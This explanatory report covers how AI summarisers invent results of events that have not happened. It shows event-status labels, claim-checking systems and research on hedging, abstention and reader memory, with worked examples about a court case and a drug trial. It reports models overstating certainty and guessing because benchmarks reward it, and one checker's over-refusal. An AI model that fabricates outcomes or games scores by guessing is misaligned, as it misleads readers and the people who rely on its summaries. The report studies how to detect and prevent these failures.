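Ma and Miyao attribute the bias to training text, in which writers tend to mention a goal when someone has reached it. They also argue that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built" but that expectations override it. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because they measured the difference in BERT, an older model that was not among the seven, and compared only four groups of verbs.

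The percentages show that a general instruction to rely only on the text can fail, and that a prompt designed to encourage doubt needs testing on events that did happen. They do not predict how often a news summary will invent a result, because the examples are short English sentences built from templates and current models are much larger than the seven in the main test.

### Lost hedges

A summary can also overstate a result by dropping a *hedge*, a word such as "may" or "suggests" that limits how strongly the writer commits to a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this kind of change happens. They define the difference in certainty between an original text *x* and a model's version *y* as

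δ = c(*y*) − c(*x*),

where c is the certainty that a text expresses. A positive δ means that the model's version is more certain. Their main measure, certainty distortion, is the share of cases in which δ is not zero, so it counts both exaggeration and excessive caution.

The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and asked them to either paraphrase each one or rewrite it for *The New York Times*. Paraphrasing changed the certainty in 37.5% to 64.0% of cases, depending on the model, and rewriting as news did so in 44.3% to 75.3%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In the news versions, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 often used conventions of science journalism, such as phrases like "Researchers have" and verbs like "discovered".

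Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which text in each pair sounded more certain. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and treated contradictory verdicts as ties. They also asked 129 people to judge a sample of 240 pairs. The people often disagreed, but the model matched their average view better than a typical individual did. The results are therefore reasonable estimates of how readers would perceive the texts, though many individual cases are debatable.

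The Claude model made 20% of sentences from radiology reports sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A newsroom should therefore summarise the original report rather than another summary of it. Prompts designed to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Setting the temperature to zero increased the distortion.

Summaries of spoken sources carry an extra risk of losing doubt because people hedge informally when they talk. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of transcripts from Japanese medical videos on YouTube. Summarising tended to remove conversational hedges, and any increase in formal hedges was too small to compensate. When an official says "I think we'll probably sign on Friday", a summary should keep the doubt, for example with "expects to sign".

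A summary also needs to keep "alleged" and "according to", because they show whose claim it is. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether a summary omits words such as "may", turns a hypothesis into a fact, or fails to attribute claims as the source does. An editor could check any sentence about an unfinished event for the same errors.

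### Labels for event status

Preserving these words is easier if the summariser first records the *event status*, which is what the sources establish about an event. The six labels below cover most news. Editors decide what evidence each label requires, and could require stronger evidence for a death or a criminal conviction.

| Status | Evidence required | Wording for Port Ellery |
|---|---|---|
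| Scheduled | An announcement or report of a future date, with no later notice of a change | "The court will hear the challenge on 14 October." |
| Under way | A source from after the start that describes the event as having begun | "The hearing has begun." |
| Alleged | A claim by an identifiable party, without independent support | "The union argues that the council skipped a required consultation." |
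| Reported by one source | One report from after the event, or several copies of it | "The court blocked the closure, the local newspaper reports." |
| Confirmed | The record of the body that acted, or two independent reports from after the event | "The council approved the closure by seven votes to four." |
| Cancelled | A notice or report that the event will not take place | "The court will not hold the hearing, because the union has withdrawn its case." |

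Each event in an article has its own label. The story of 6 October, for example, contains a scheduled hearing, an alleged failure to consult and a vote confirmed in the minutes. A postponed hearing keeps the label "scheduled", with its new date or a note that the court has not set one.

An official record is also better evidence for some facts than others. The minutes can confirm how the council voted, but a council statement that it consulted the public would not settle the dispute with the union. Both sides' claims would remain allegations until the court, or someone else in a position to know, established what happened.

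### When the scheduled date passes

An event's scheduled date can pass without the event taking place. Courts postpone hearings and companies miss launch dates, so date injection alone cannot establish what happened.

The summariser should therefore report an outcome only if a source that appeared after the event states it. Ordinary software can check the timing by comparing the source's publication date with the date of the event. If Apple's software had had the date of the final, this check would have blocked the Littler alert, because the BBC published its story before the match. A short headline may not include the date of the next stage, so a summariser of headlines should also never report a later stage than the headline does.

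A source that passes the date test may still not contain the result. A page may show a new date because an editor corrected a spelling mistake, and an article from the evening of the hearing may repeat a preview written that morning. The passage itself has to state the outcome. If the source and the event have the same date, the software has to compare times as well. Cancellations are an exception to the date test, because a court can announce on 12 October that it will not sit on 14 October.

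### A template with room for no result

The model can fill in a short record for each event before it writes the summary. On 7 October, the record for the hearing would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Regional court hears the challenge to the Marsh Lane closure, 14 October |
| Status | Scheduled |
| Latest source and its date | Local newspaper, 6 October |
| Outcome or outcome statement | No outcome due before 14 October |

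The last field must accept something other than a result. Suppose a developer instead requires a field called "ruling" and allows only the values "closure blocked" and "closure upheld". Before the court rules, both values are false, so the model has to invent a ruling. A free-text field with the same name is less restrictive, but the name still suggests that a ruling exists.

Letting the model write "none reported" means it doesn't have to invent an outcome, but this may not be enough. The models in Ma and Miyao's test could answer "unknown", but most of them almost never did under the basic prompt. A safer design has the software insert "none reported" itself when no source is more recent than the event. The model then has to look for a result only when a source could contain one.

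### What exactly has nobody confirmed?

Writers often use the following sentences interchangeably, but they make different claims.

| Sentence | What it describes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The court has not ruled." | The world | A current source showing that the case is still open, such as the court's own list of pending cases |
| "The sources report no ruling." | The documents supplied | A reading of all the documents |
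| "A search on 21 October found no ruling." | The search | A record of where and when the search ran, and whether it worked |

When a model has only an old article about a court case, its summary can describe what the article contains but cannot establish that the court has still not ruled. The summary should mention a search only if the model ran one, and it should not report a failed search as one that found nothing. For example, if the court's website is down, the summary should say that the newsroom could not check it.

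The date in an outcome statement can also mislead. A reader may take "As of 21 October, the sources report no ruling" as current even if the newest source is from 15 October. Including the newest source's date shows the reader that the sources don't cover the six days in between.

### A ruling due yesterday

Suppose the court hears the Port Ellery case on 14 October and the judge says she will rule on 20 October. On 21 October, the newsroom's newest source is the local newspaper's report of the hearing, dated 15 October. The newsroom searches the court's website and local news, and both searches work but return no ruling.

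A model could make several mistakes with this material:

- "The court blocked the closure yesterday" invents a result.
- "The court ruled on the closure yesterday" gives no result but still invents a ruling.
- "The court has delayed its ruling" treats the lack of a report as evidence of a postponement.
- "The court has not yet ruled" may be true, but the newsroom cannot know that. The judge may have ruled late in the day, before anyone published the decision.

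The record separates what the newsroom knows from what it does not:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Regional court rules on the Marsh Lane closure, due 20 October |
| Status | Scheduled; date passed |
| Latest source and its date | Local newspaper, 15 October |
| Outcome or outcome statement | No ruling found in searches of the court's website and local news on 21 October |

A good summary would be:

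> The regional court heard the union's challenge to the Marsh Lane closure on 14 October, and the judge planned to rule on 20 October. The latest report available is from 15 October. A search of the court's website and local news on 21 October found no ruling.

In a shorter format, "The court was due to rule on 20 October; a search the next day found no decision" keeps the essential information. A notification too short for that can read "Ruling on Marsh Lane closure was due 20 October".

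### A trial past its completion date

Research summaries have a similar problem with clinical trials, which researchers list in public registries before they have results. Suppose a registry lists a trial of Velmorin, an invented migraine drug, with a target of 240 participants and an estimated completion date of 30 June 2026. The researchers last updated the entry on 12 February 2026, when they were still recruiting. On 7 October, the registry shows no results, and a search of a database of medical papers for the drug's name and the trial's registration number finds none either.

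"A trial completed in June found that Velmorin prevents migraines" presents an estimated completion date as fact and the trial's purpose as its finding. "The trial ended in June without results" is also wrong, because the researchers may still be recruiting or analysing the data. The registry entry doesn't include a reason for the missing results, so a model has no basis for adding that their absence suggests the drug failed.

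The trial's completion and the publication of its results are separate events, so each needs its own record.

| Event | Status | Latest source and its date | Outcome or outcome statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial finishes, estimated for 30 June 2026 | Under way when last updated | Registry entry, 12 February 2026 | The entry does not show whether the trial has finished |
| Researchers publish results | No date given | Registry and database of papers, searched 7 October 2026 | The searches found no published results |

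The second event does not fit any of the six labels, because nobody has announced a date for it. Leaving the status open is better than choosing the nearest label. A good summary would be:

> Researchers registered a trial of Velmorin for migraine with a target of 240 participants and an estimated completion date of 30 June 2026. The registry entry, last updated in February, does not show whether the trial has finished. Searches on 7 October of the registry and a database of medical papers found no published results.

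If the manufacturer later announces success in a press release, the status of the result becomes "reported by one source". The summary should name the manufacturer, since it has an interest in the outcome.

### Stale and unnecessary outcome statements

An outcome statement can become false within minutes. If the judge publishes her ruling at noon on 21 October, an hour after the newsroom publishes its summary, "the court has not yet ruled" becomes false. The dated sentence about the search remains accurate, but a reader who opens the page in November still learns nothing about the decision. The newsroom should therefore schedule another search whenever it publishes an outcome statement and replace the statement once a source reports the result.

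A model can also repeat an older article's statement that no outcome has been confirmed, even when a newer article gives the outcome. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) provides StreamSum, a benchmark for a related problem. It contains news-style timelines with four or five updates, in which the early reports are plausible but incomplete and the later ones change the main interpretation. A correct summary has to reflect the final state. The summariser should therefore fill in the outcome field from the latest source that covers the event and ignore earlier statements that the result is pending.

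Some summarisers go too far and add a disclaimer to every item. "The council approved the closure in June, although no outcome has been confirmed" casts doubt on a vote that the minutes record. Apple's red warning has the same weakness, because it applies to both correct and incorrect summaries, so readers can't tell which headlines to check. An outcome statement is useful when the expected date has passed or when the reader has asked for the result. Before 14 October, "the court will hear the challenge on 14 October" already makes clear that there is no ruling, so a disclaimer is unnecessary.

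### Questions that assume an event

A reader can introduce a fabricated event by asking "Why did the court block the Marsh Lane closure?" The question assumes there was a ruling, and a model that only gives reasons for the ruling repeats that assumption, as some chatbots did with the altered questions in the test by Suzgun and colleagues.

Asking the model whether a question's assumptions are sound may not help much. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested this on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the assumptions were sound, its average score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others, so it endorsed most of the false assumptions too.

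The wording of a question also matters. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites earlier research on health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the question presupposed them more strongly. "Did the court block the closure?" is therefore probably safer than "Why did the court block the closure?" A system can make this change itself by extracting the assumed event, searching for it with a neutral question and filling in the event record before it writes an answer.

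On 21 October, a bad answer would be "The court blocked the closure because the council skipped a required consultation." This invents the ruling and also turns the union's argument into a finding by the court. A better answer corrects the assumption first and then provides what the sources do contain:

> A search on 21 October found no ruling on the closure. The court heard the case on 14 October and was due to rule on 20 October. The union argued that the council had skipped a legally required consultation.

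If the court has blocked the closure, the model should give the reasons in the judgment without commenting on the question. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general. The model should therefore challenge an assumption only after comparing it with current sources. A model that relies on memory might tell a reader that there was no ruling if the court ruled after the model's training cutoff.

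## Checking each claim in the draft

A model can fill in an event record correctly and still write a sentence that the record does not support. To catch such sentences, developers use a *claim check*, which tests whether a passage supports one statement in a summary. These checks can find most unsupported statements, but they also flag many correct ones. Systems that automatically rewrite the draft sometimes replace one error with another.

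### From sentence to verdict

Suppose the local newspaper's report of 15 October contains this passage:

> At Wednesday's hearing, the judge said that if she found the council had not consulted the public, the city would have to do so before closing the terminal.

A model's draft summary includes this sentence:

> The judge said on 15 October that if she found the council had not consulted the public, the city would have to do so before closing it.

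The draft has one mistake. The hearing took place on Wednesday 14 October, and the model used the date of the article instead.

A claim check begins by splitting the draft into single statements. A careless split could produce these:

| Statement | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge discussed a consultation. | Supported | The split dropped the date, so nobody checks it |
| The city will have to consult the public. | Unsupported | The split dropped the condition |
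| The council skipped a consultation. | Unsupported | The split turned the condition into a fact |

This check misses the wrong date and reports two errors that aren't in the draft. A careful split keeps the date with the action and the condition with its consequence:

- On 15 October 2026, the judge in the Marsh Lane case discussed a public consultation.
- The judge in the Marsh Lane case said that the city would have to consult the public before closing the ferry terminal if she found that the council had skipped this step.

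Each statement now makes sense by itself because it names the case and uses "the terminal" instead of "it". The software should take such details from the draft or its sources. A model that fills them in from memory could introduce a new error.

The checker then finds the passage that best matches each statement. It also needs the article's publication date to work out which date a word like "Wednesday" refers to.

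The last question is whether the passage supports the statement. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, treat every unsupported claim as hallucinated, whether the document contradicts it or merely fails to confirm it. An editor needs to know which of these has happened, because the repairs differ:

| Result of the check | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The passage contradicts the claim | Correct it from the passage | "15 October" becomes "14 October" |
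| The passage supports a weaker claim | Soften it | "The council skipped a consultation" becomes "The union argues that the council skipped a consultation" |
| No passage supports the claim | Find another source or delete it | "The court has blocked the closure" goes |

Softening a claim is often the right repair in research summaries, which tend to drop qualifiers. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) gives an example in which a summary turned the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into an endorsement of an effective and safe treatment. Any repaired sentence needs to be checked again.

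Splitting claims and restoring their context may matter less for judging them than for correcting them. Si and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to do both to their test claims, then ran ten checkers on the results. Restoring context changed no checker's average score by more than 0.3 points out of 100, and splitting changed none by more than 0.5. Splitting may still help with correction, because a verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show which part to change.

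### Systems that correct their own drafts

Some systems carry out the whole process without an editor. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two of them, Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) and RARR. Both write questions about a draft, look for answers and then rewrite the draft to match what they find. CoVe's prompt contains only instructions, while RARR's also includes six worked examples that encourage it to change as little as possible.

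The researchers ran both systems on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with 819 news summaries from the SummEdits test collection. Its makers had introduced errors by altering names and relationships in summaries of 2023 news. The systems took evidence from the model's memory, results from one of three search engines, or the original article. A language model given a separate prompt then scored the factual accuracy of each rewritten summary, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

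| Evidence | CoVe | RARR |
|---|---|---|
| Model's memory | 45 | 62 |
| Google snippets | 50 | 56 |
| Bing snippets | 46 | 60 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 42 | 49 |
| Original article | 63 | 67 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that effective correction requires external search, but their figures don't clearly support this. RARR's factual accuracy was lower with every search engine than with no search. Its overall quality score rose from 65 to 67 with Google and 69 with Bing, and its rewrites contradicted the correct summaries less often with those two engines. Both systems did best on all these measures when they used the original article as evidence. This is unsurprising, because the errors were departures from the article, but it means a newsroom should check a draft against its own sources before searching the web.

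Giving RARR passages from full web pages instead of search snippets lowered its factual accuracy to 51 with Google and 50 with Bing. The researchers found that RARR often worked irrelevant passages into the summary.

Some corrections caused new errors. One draft reported the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up, but wrongly called the company "thriving". RARR changed this to "struggling" and changed little else in the sentence. CoVe fixed the same word and reported the arrest, but then added that there was "no information or news updates regarding the CEO's arrest". This addition was an over-refusal, because the draft had been right about the arrest.

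In another case, a draft wrongly described a new image of Pandora's Cluster, a group of galaxies, as old and as helping biologists instead of astronomers. Using Google snippets, CoVe rejected the claim about biologists but wrote only that the James Webb Space Telescope was "capable of capturing" images of the cluster, omitting the news that it had taken one.

Twenty-five computer science students rated the two systems' rewrites of ten summaries and gave RARR's a higher average score (0.68 to 0.54). This result and the examples favour small edits over free rewriting. But the paper gives no scores for the uncorrected summaries, so it doesn't show whether either system improved them.

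### Several sources and two judges

Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, do include an uncorrected baseline. Their system, which they published in August 2026, draws on three kinds of evidence for each claim: the first 2,000 characters of the article, the openings of three Wikipedia entries, and five search snippets from DuckDuckGo. Two models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then rate how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 for full support to 1 for full contradiction. If the ratings are λ₁ and λ₂, the claim's score is

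s = (λ₁ + λ₂) / 2.

A third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrites the claim if *s* is above 0.5. The system repeats the process up to three times.

This rule lets some errors through. If one judge gives a false claim 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays. A claim also gets 0.5 and stays when neither judge has any evidence about it. An invented ruling is hard to catch because an article written before the ruling was due may contain nothing that contradicts it.

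Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 SummEdits summaries, 57 of them faulty. The table shows a factuality score from Qwen-Plus and, from a separate model, the average probability that a summary contradicts the correct version.

| Summaries | Factuality before | Factuality after | Contradiction before | Contradiction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 faithful | 99 | 99 | 2% | 2% |
| 57 faulty | 67 | 69 | 72% | 69% |
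| All 100 | 81 | 82 | 42% | 40% |

The system did not damage any of the faithful summaries, which is an advantage over free rewriting, but it also left most of the faulty ones unchanged. Xie and Ni attribute the small overall gain to the many summaries that already had high scores, but more than half of the summaries in their sample contained an error. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3, the system made no edits, and no score changed by more than two points. They present this as evidence of robustness, but it also shows that the edits had achieved little.

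Their system raised the factuality score of their summaries by one point, from 81 to 82. Their headline comparison shows a 22-point lead over RARR with Bing, which scored 60, but their summaries already had 21 of those points before correction. They also copied the score of 60 from the earlier paper, which used a larger sample and a different judge.

Three people with training in journalism or related fields also rated 50 summaries before and after correction. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This increase is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the system changed one summary in ten, the changed summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points each, when the largest possible gain is four.

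### Whether two judges are independent

A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Xie and Ni chose judges from different companies for this reason, and did not use Qwen-Plus as a judge so that it would not assess its own output. Both precautions are sensible, but Xie and Ni did not measure how often the two judges were wrong about the same claim.

Suppose each judge misses a share *m* of the unsupported claims, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

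*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If two judges each miss 20% of unsupported claims, both will miss 4% of them when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. If they miss exactly the same claims, both will miss 20%, and the second judge will catch nothing that the first missed.

Models from different companies may well make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same public text. Two judges whose training data on Port Ellery predates May would both identify Daniel Hale as mayor. Models can also share mistakes when one is trained on another's output. Si and colleagues trained their checker on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2, so a DeepSeek model added as a second judge would probably not be fully independent of it.

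Judges trained on different data can still make the same errors. In Xie and Ni's system, both judges receive the same evidence and the same list of claims. If the step that splits the draft into claims drops a date, neither judge can detect that the date is wrong.

A newsroom can measure how often two judges miss the same errors by planting 100 known errors in its summaries. If each judge misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should share about four. If they share 15, the second judge is hardly worth adding. When judges disagree about a claim, sending it to an editor is safer than averaging their ratings, since one of them may have flagged a real error.

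### FaithLens, a trained checker

Instead of prompting a general-purpose model, a developer can train a smaller one only to check claims. FaithLens, one such model, has 8 billion parameters and gives a verdict and an explanation that an editor can use to find the error.

Si and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B and 52,000 public examples of claims with known verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote an explanation and reached a verdict for each example. The researchers kept an example only if that verdict was correct and the explanation made Llama more confident in it. They then filtered the examples for variety and trained Llama on the remaining 28,000. Finally, they improved the model by trial and error on further examples, rewarding correct verdicts, the right output format, and explanations that led a Llama model without this training to the correct verdict.

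Over 12 sets of test claims, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 score of 86.4, compared with 56.3 for the untrained Llama and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. An F1 score combines *precision*, the share of a checker's flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of errors that it catches. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unsupported and supported claims, so a checker can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

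FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and which one scores higher depends on the material. FaithLens scored lower on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles (84.9 against 87.9) and higher on summaries of BBC articles (79.0 against 72.7). They differ more clearly in cost. Checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so a newsroom could afford to check every sentence with FaithLens.

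Like any checker of this kind, FaithLens compares a claim only with the document it receives, so it can't catch a mistake in that document.

### What a checker does to 1,000 claims

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones.

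| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged claims are unsupported, a precision of 30%. Of the 865 claims that pass, 10 are unsupported, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.2%.

Deleting everything the checker flags would remove 95 sound statements along with 40 bad ones. Some of the 95 might be well-established facts that readers need, so an editor should review each flagged claim before deleting it. At two minutes a claim, reviewing 135 flags takes four and a half hours, compared with more than 33 hours for all 1,000 claims. The 10 bad claims the checker missed will still reach readers.

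The flags become less reliable as the summariser improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would catch eight and wrongly flag 99, and its precision would fall to about 7%. Editors may stop taking the flags seriously when so many are false.

These assumptions are realistic. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a small language model as it processed a summary. On a standard collection of summaries, one of the best versions had 31% precision and 79% recall, though it judged whole summaries instead of single claims. A fine-tuned model in their comparison had the opposite balance, with 77% precision and 59% recall. A newsroom with few editors might prefer that model, though it would miss more errors.

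Lakara and colleagues also tested three small models on detecting errors in their own summaries. Precision was 93% for the smallest model and 48% for the largest, and the researchers infer that more faithful models make errors that are harder to detect. But part of the drop occurs because the largest model had fewer faulty summaries to find, 31 out of 100 compared with 76 for the smallest. With 31 faulty summaries, a detector with the smallest model's recall and false-alarm rate would have had a precision of about 65%.

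### Training on the results

A developer can also use the verdicts to train the summariser to make fewer errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, did this using labels on the exact words that were wrong. Four small models summarised news articles and everyday conversations, and GPT-4o marked every phrase that was inconsistent with the source. This produced 111,897 training summaries, about 43% of which had at least one marked phrase.

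The researchers compared three ways of using the marks. *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training step for the marked words, making the model less likely to produce them. *Unlikelihood training* has the same aim but a different penalty. If the model gives a marked word the probability *p*, the penalty is

−ε log(1 − *p*),

where ε sets how much the faulty summaries count. Leaving ε aside, the penalty is 2.3 when *p* is 0.9 and only 0.1 when *p* is 0.1, so the pressure fades as the word becomes unlikely. With gradient ascent it doesn't fade, because training can always gain by making the word even less likely. That may be why the models stopped producing coherent text when the researchers raised ε. In *task vector negation*, one copy of the model learns from faithful summaries and another from faulty ones, and the developer subtracts part of what the second copy learned.

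GPT-4o also scored the results for consistency with the source, on a scale that goes up to 5. These are the scores for summaries of conversations:

| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.04 | 4.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.09 | 4.64 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.17 | 4.75 |
| Task vector negation | 4.01 | 4.76 |

The gains are modest, and task vector negation slightly lowered the smaller model's score. GPT-4o both marked the errors and graded the results, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly. Huang and colleagues did not validate GPT-4o's judgements. The improvement is probably real, though, because AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also rose, including on both sets of news articles.

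In one of their examples, a model still invents an outcome after the training. Robert offers to collect some balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address, but the conversation ends before she sends it. The summary from task vector negation says that Pam provided the address, while the one from unlikelihood training correctly says that Robert asked for it.

Lakara and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, trained on pairs of complete summaries. They took a good summary, had a language model swap its facts for false ones and add unsupported material, and trained the summariser to prefer the original. For a source *x*, a good summary *g* and a bad one *b*, the method minimises

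−log σ(β[log(π(*g*|*x*)/π₀(*g*|*x*)) − log(π(*b*|*x*)/π₀(*b*|*x*))]).

Here π is the probability that the model generates a given summary during training, and π₀ is that probability before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good summary gains probability relative to the bad one.

The table shows the average share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful to the source in summaries by Qwen2.5 models of four sizes.

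| Model size | Before training | After training on good summaries | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Adding bad examples to the good summaries used in training helped only the two smallest models. The smallest model reached 71% when the bad examples contained only swapped facts. Adding a little unsupported text raised this to 77%, but adding heavily rewritten summaries as well lowered it to 74%, perhaps because the model could then tell good summaries from bad by their style.

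Training on a checker's verdicts also passes on the checker's mistakes. In the example of 1,000 claims, 95 of the 135 flags were wrong, so a developer who used every flag as a bad example would mostly be teaching the model to avoid supported statements. The model might also learn to write less, since short summaries contain fewer errors. Rewarding abstention carries a similar risk. For this reason, Lakara and colleagues compared their trained models on the average of faithfulness and completeness, although they chose each model's version by faithfulness alone.

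### Reading the source beside the draft

An editor who reviews a draft from memory may miss errors because the draft has changed what she remembers. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested a similar effect in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), with 328 adults recruited online. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* describes the procedure. Participants watched an animated video in which a car reaches a junction with a stop sign or a yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary by ChatGPT that named either the correct sign or the other one. The researchers then asked which sign had been in the video.

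The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026) reports that 83.6% of participants answered correctly after an accurate summary, compared with 44.8% after a misleading one. Skimming does not explain the difference. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports that participants read the summary one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before continuing.

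Readers of the misleading summary were not significantly more accurate when they believed an AI had written it. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports that 46.3% of their answers were correct, compared with 43.4% among those who believed a person had written it. The same article claims that the misleading summary gave more than half of its readers a false memory. This overstates the effect, because 16.4% of those who read the accurate summary also got the sign wrong. Some of the 39-point gap between the groups may also come from the accurate summary reminding people of the right sign.

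The participants had watched a video instead of reading an article, and they had to answer from memory without going back to it. An editor works under different conditions, so the 44.8% doesn't predict how many errors a newsroom would miss. But the experiment does show that having seen the original first is weak protection, and an editor, unlike the participants, can open the source and check.

She should therefore read each claim with its passage beside it, even if she knows the story well. Noting the main facts from the source before reading the draft is safer still. For Port Ellery on 21 October, the note would be "heard 14 October, ruling due 20 October, no ruling found". If the draft then reports a ruling, it will conflict with her note.

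She also needs to check the source for anything important the draft leaves out, because a claim check tests only what the draft contains. Sim, Eiger and Kohno had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of two such videos, and Techno-Science reports that 19 did not mention the collision. Every sentence in such a summary could pass a claim check, yet the reader would not learn that the car hit someone.

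## Deciding when to withhold a claim

When a claim check finds weak evidence for a sentence, someone still has to decide whether to keep it. The right choice depends on how likely the claim is to be true and on how much harm it would do to report a fabricated event or leave out a real one. Most tests of language models ignore these harms, which may be one reason models so rarely withhold a claim.

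### Why guessing pays

A student who leaves an exam question blank gets no marks, so she loses nothing by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers put language models in the same position. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

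"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the model has not seen at all. Its proof shows that, for facts of this kind, the error rate after this stage should be at least about that high. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The outcomes of local court cases probably behave similarly, since few publications report them.

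Later training could still stop the inventions. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which developers compete, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, is worth 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains an invention.

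Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing conclusive. The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but not that competing for high scores caused today's models to guess. None of the ten benchmarks tests news summaries.

### A rule for when to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers and stating it in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*, between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is

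*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives

*p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*,

and since both sides contain −*pt*, what remains is *p* > *t*. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

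| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 | Withhold |
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 | Answer |

A confidence threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty for a wrong answer 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 9. A threshold of zero carries no penalty, as in ordinary grading, which rewards guessing.

Several exams for people have used penalties like these, including India's engineering and medical entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the penalty in advance. Kalai and colleagues want models to be told it too, because a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to be about as cautious as the tester wanted.

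According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search was the only tool in an older test to answer all 200 queries. It was completely accurate on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%. If partly right answers earn nothing, ordinary grading gives it 28 points per hundred queries, but subtracting 1 point for each completely wrong answer lowers its score to −29. A tool that declined every query would have scored higher, at 0.

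### When the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that the model's confidence is *calibrated*. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. Suppose a model is 80% confident in each of a set of claims, but only 60% of them are true. With a penalty of 3, its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per claim, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of its training, but Kalai and colleagues note that later training can make calibration worse.

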